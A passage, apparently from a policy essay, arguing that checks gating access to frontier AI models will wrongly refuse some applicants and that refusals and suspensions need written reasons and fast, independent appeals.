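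The checks will refuse some honest applicants. If they wrongly reject 2% of 20,000 applicants, 400 people or businesses will be refused by mistake. Others will lose access because an inspection was inconclusive. The House bill on export checks warns that failed or inconclusive checks can lead the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to put people on watch lists by mistake.

A refused applicant should get a written reason that cites a published criterion, and someone who had no part in the refusal should decide any appeal. This is especially important when the government chooses the customers, as it did for some new models in 2026. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the AI companies to the government.

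Suspensions need a faster appeal than refusals, because a clinic may have patients waiting. If Northside had really been running a health campaign, the panel should have been able to restore its full access within a day or two, before the hearing on day 60.
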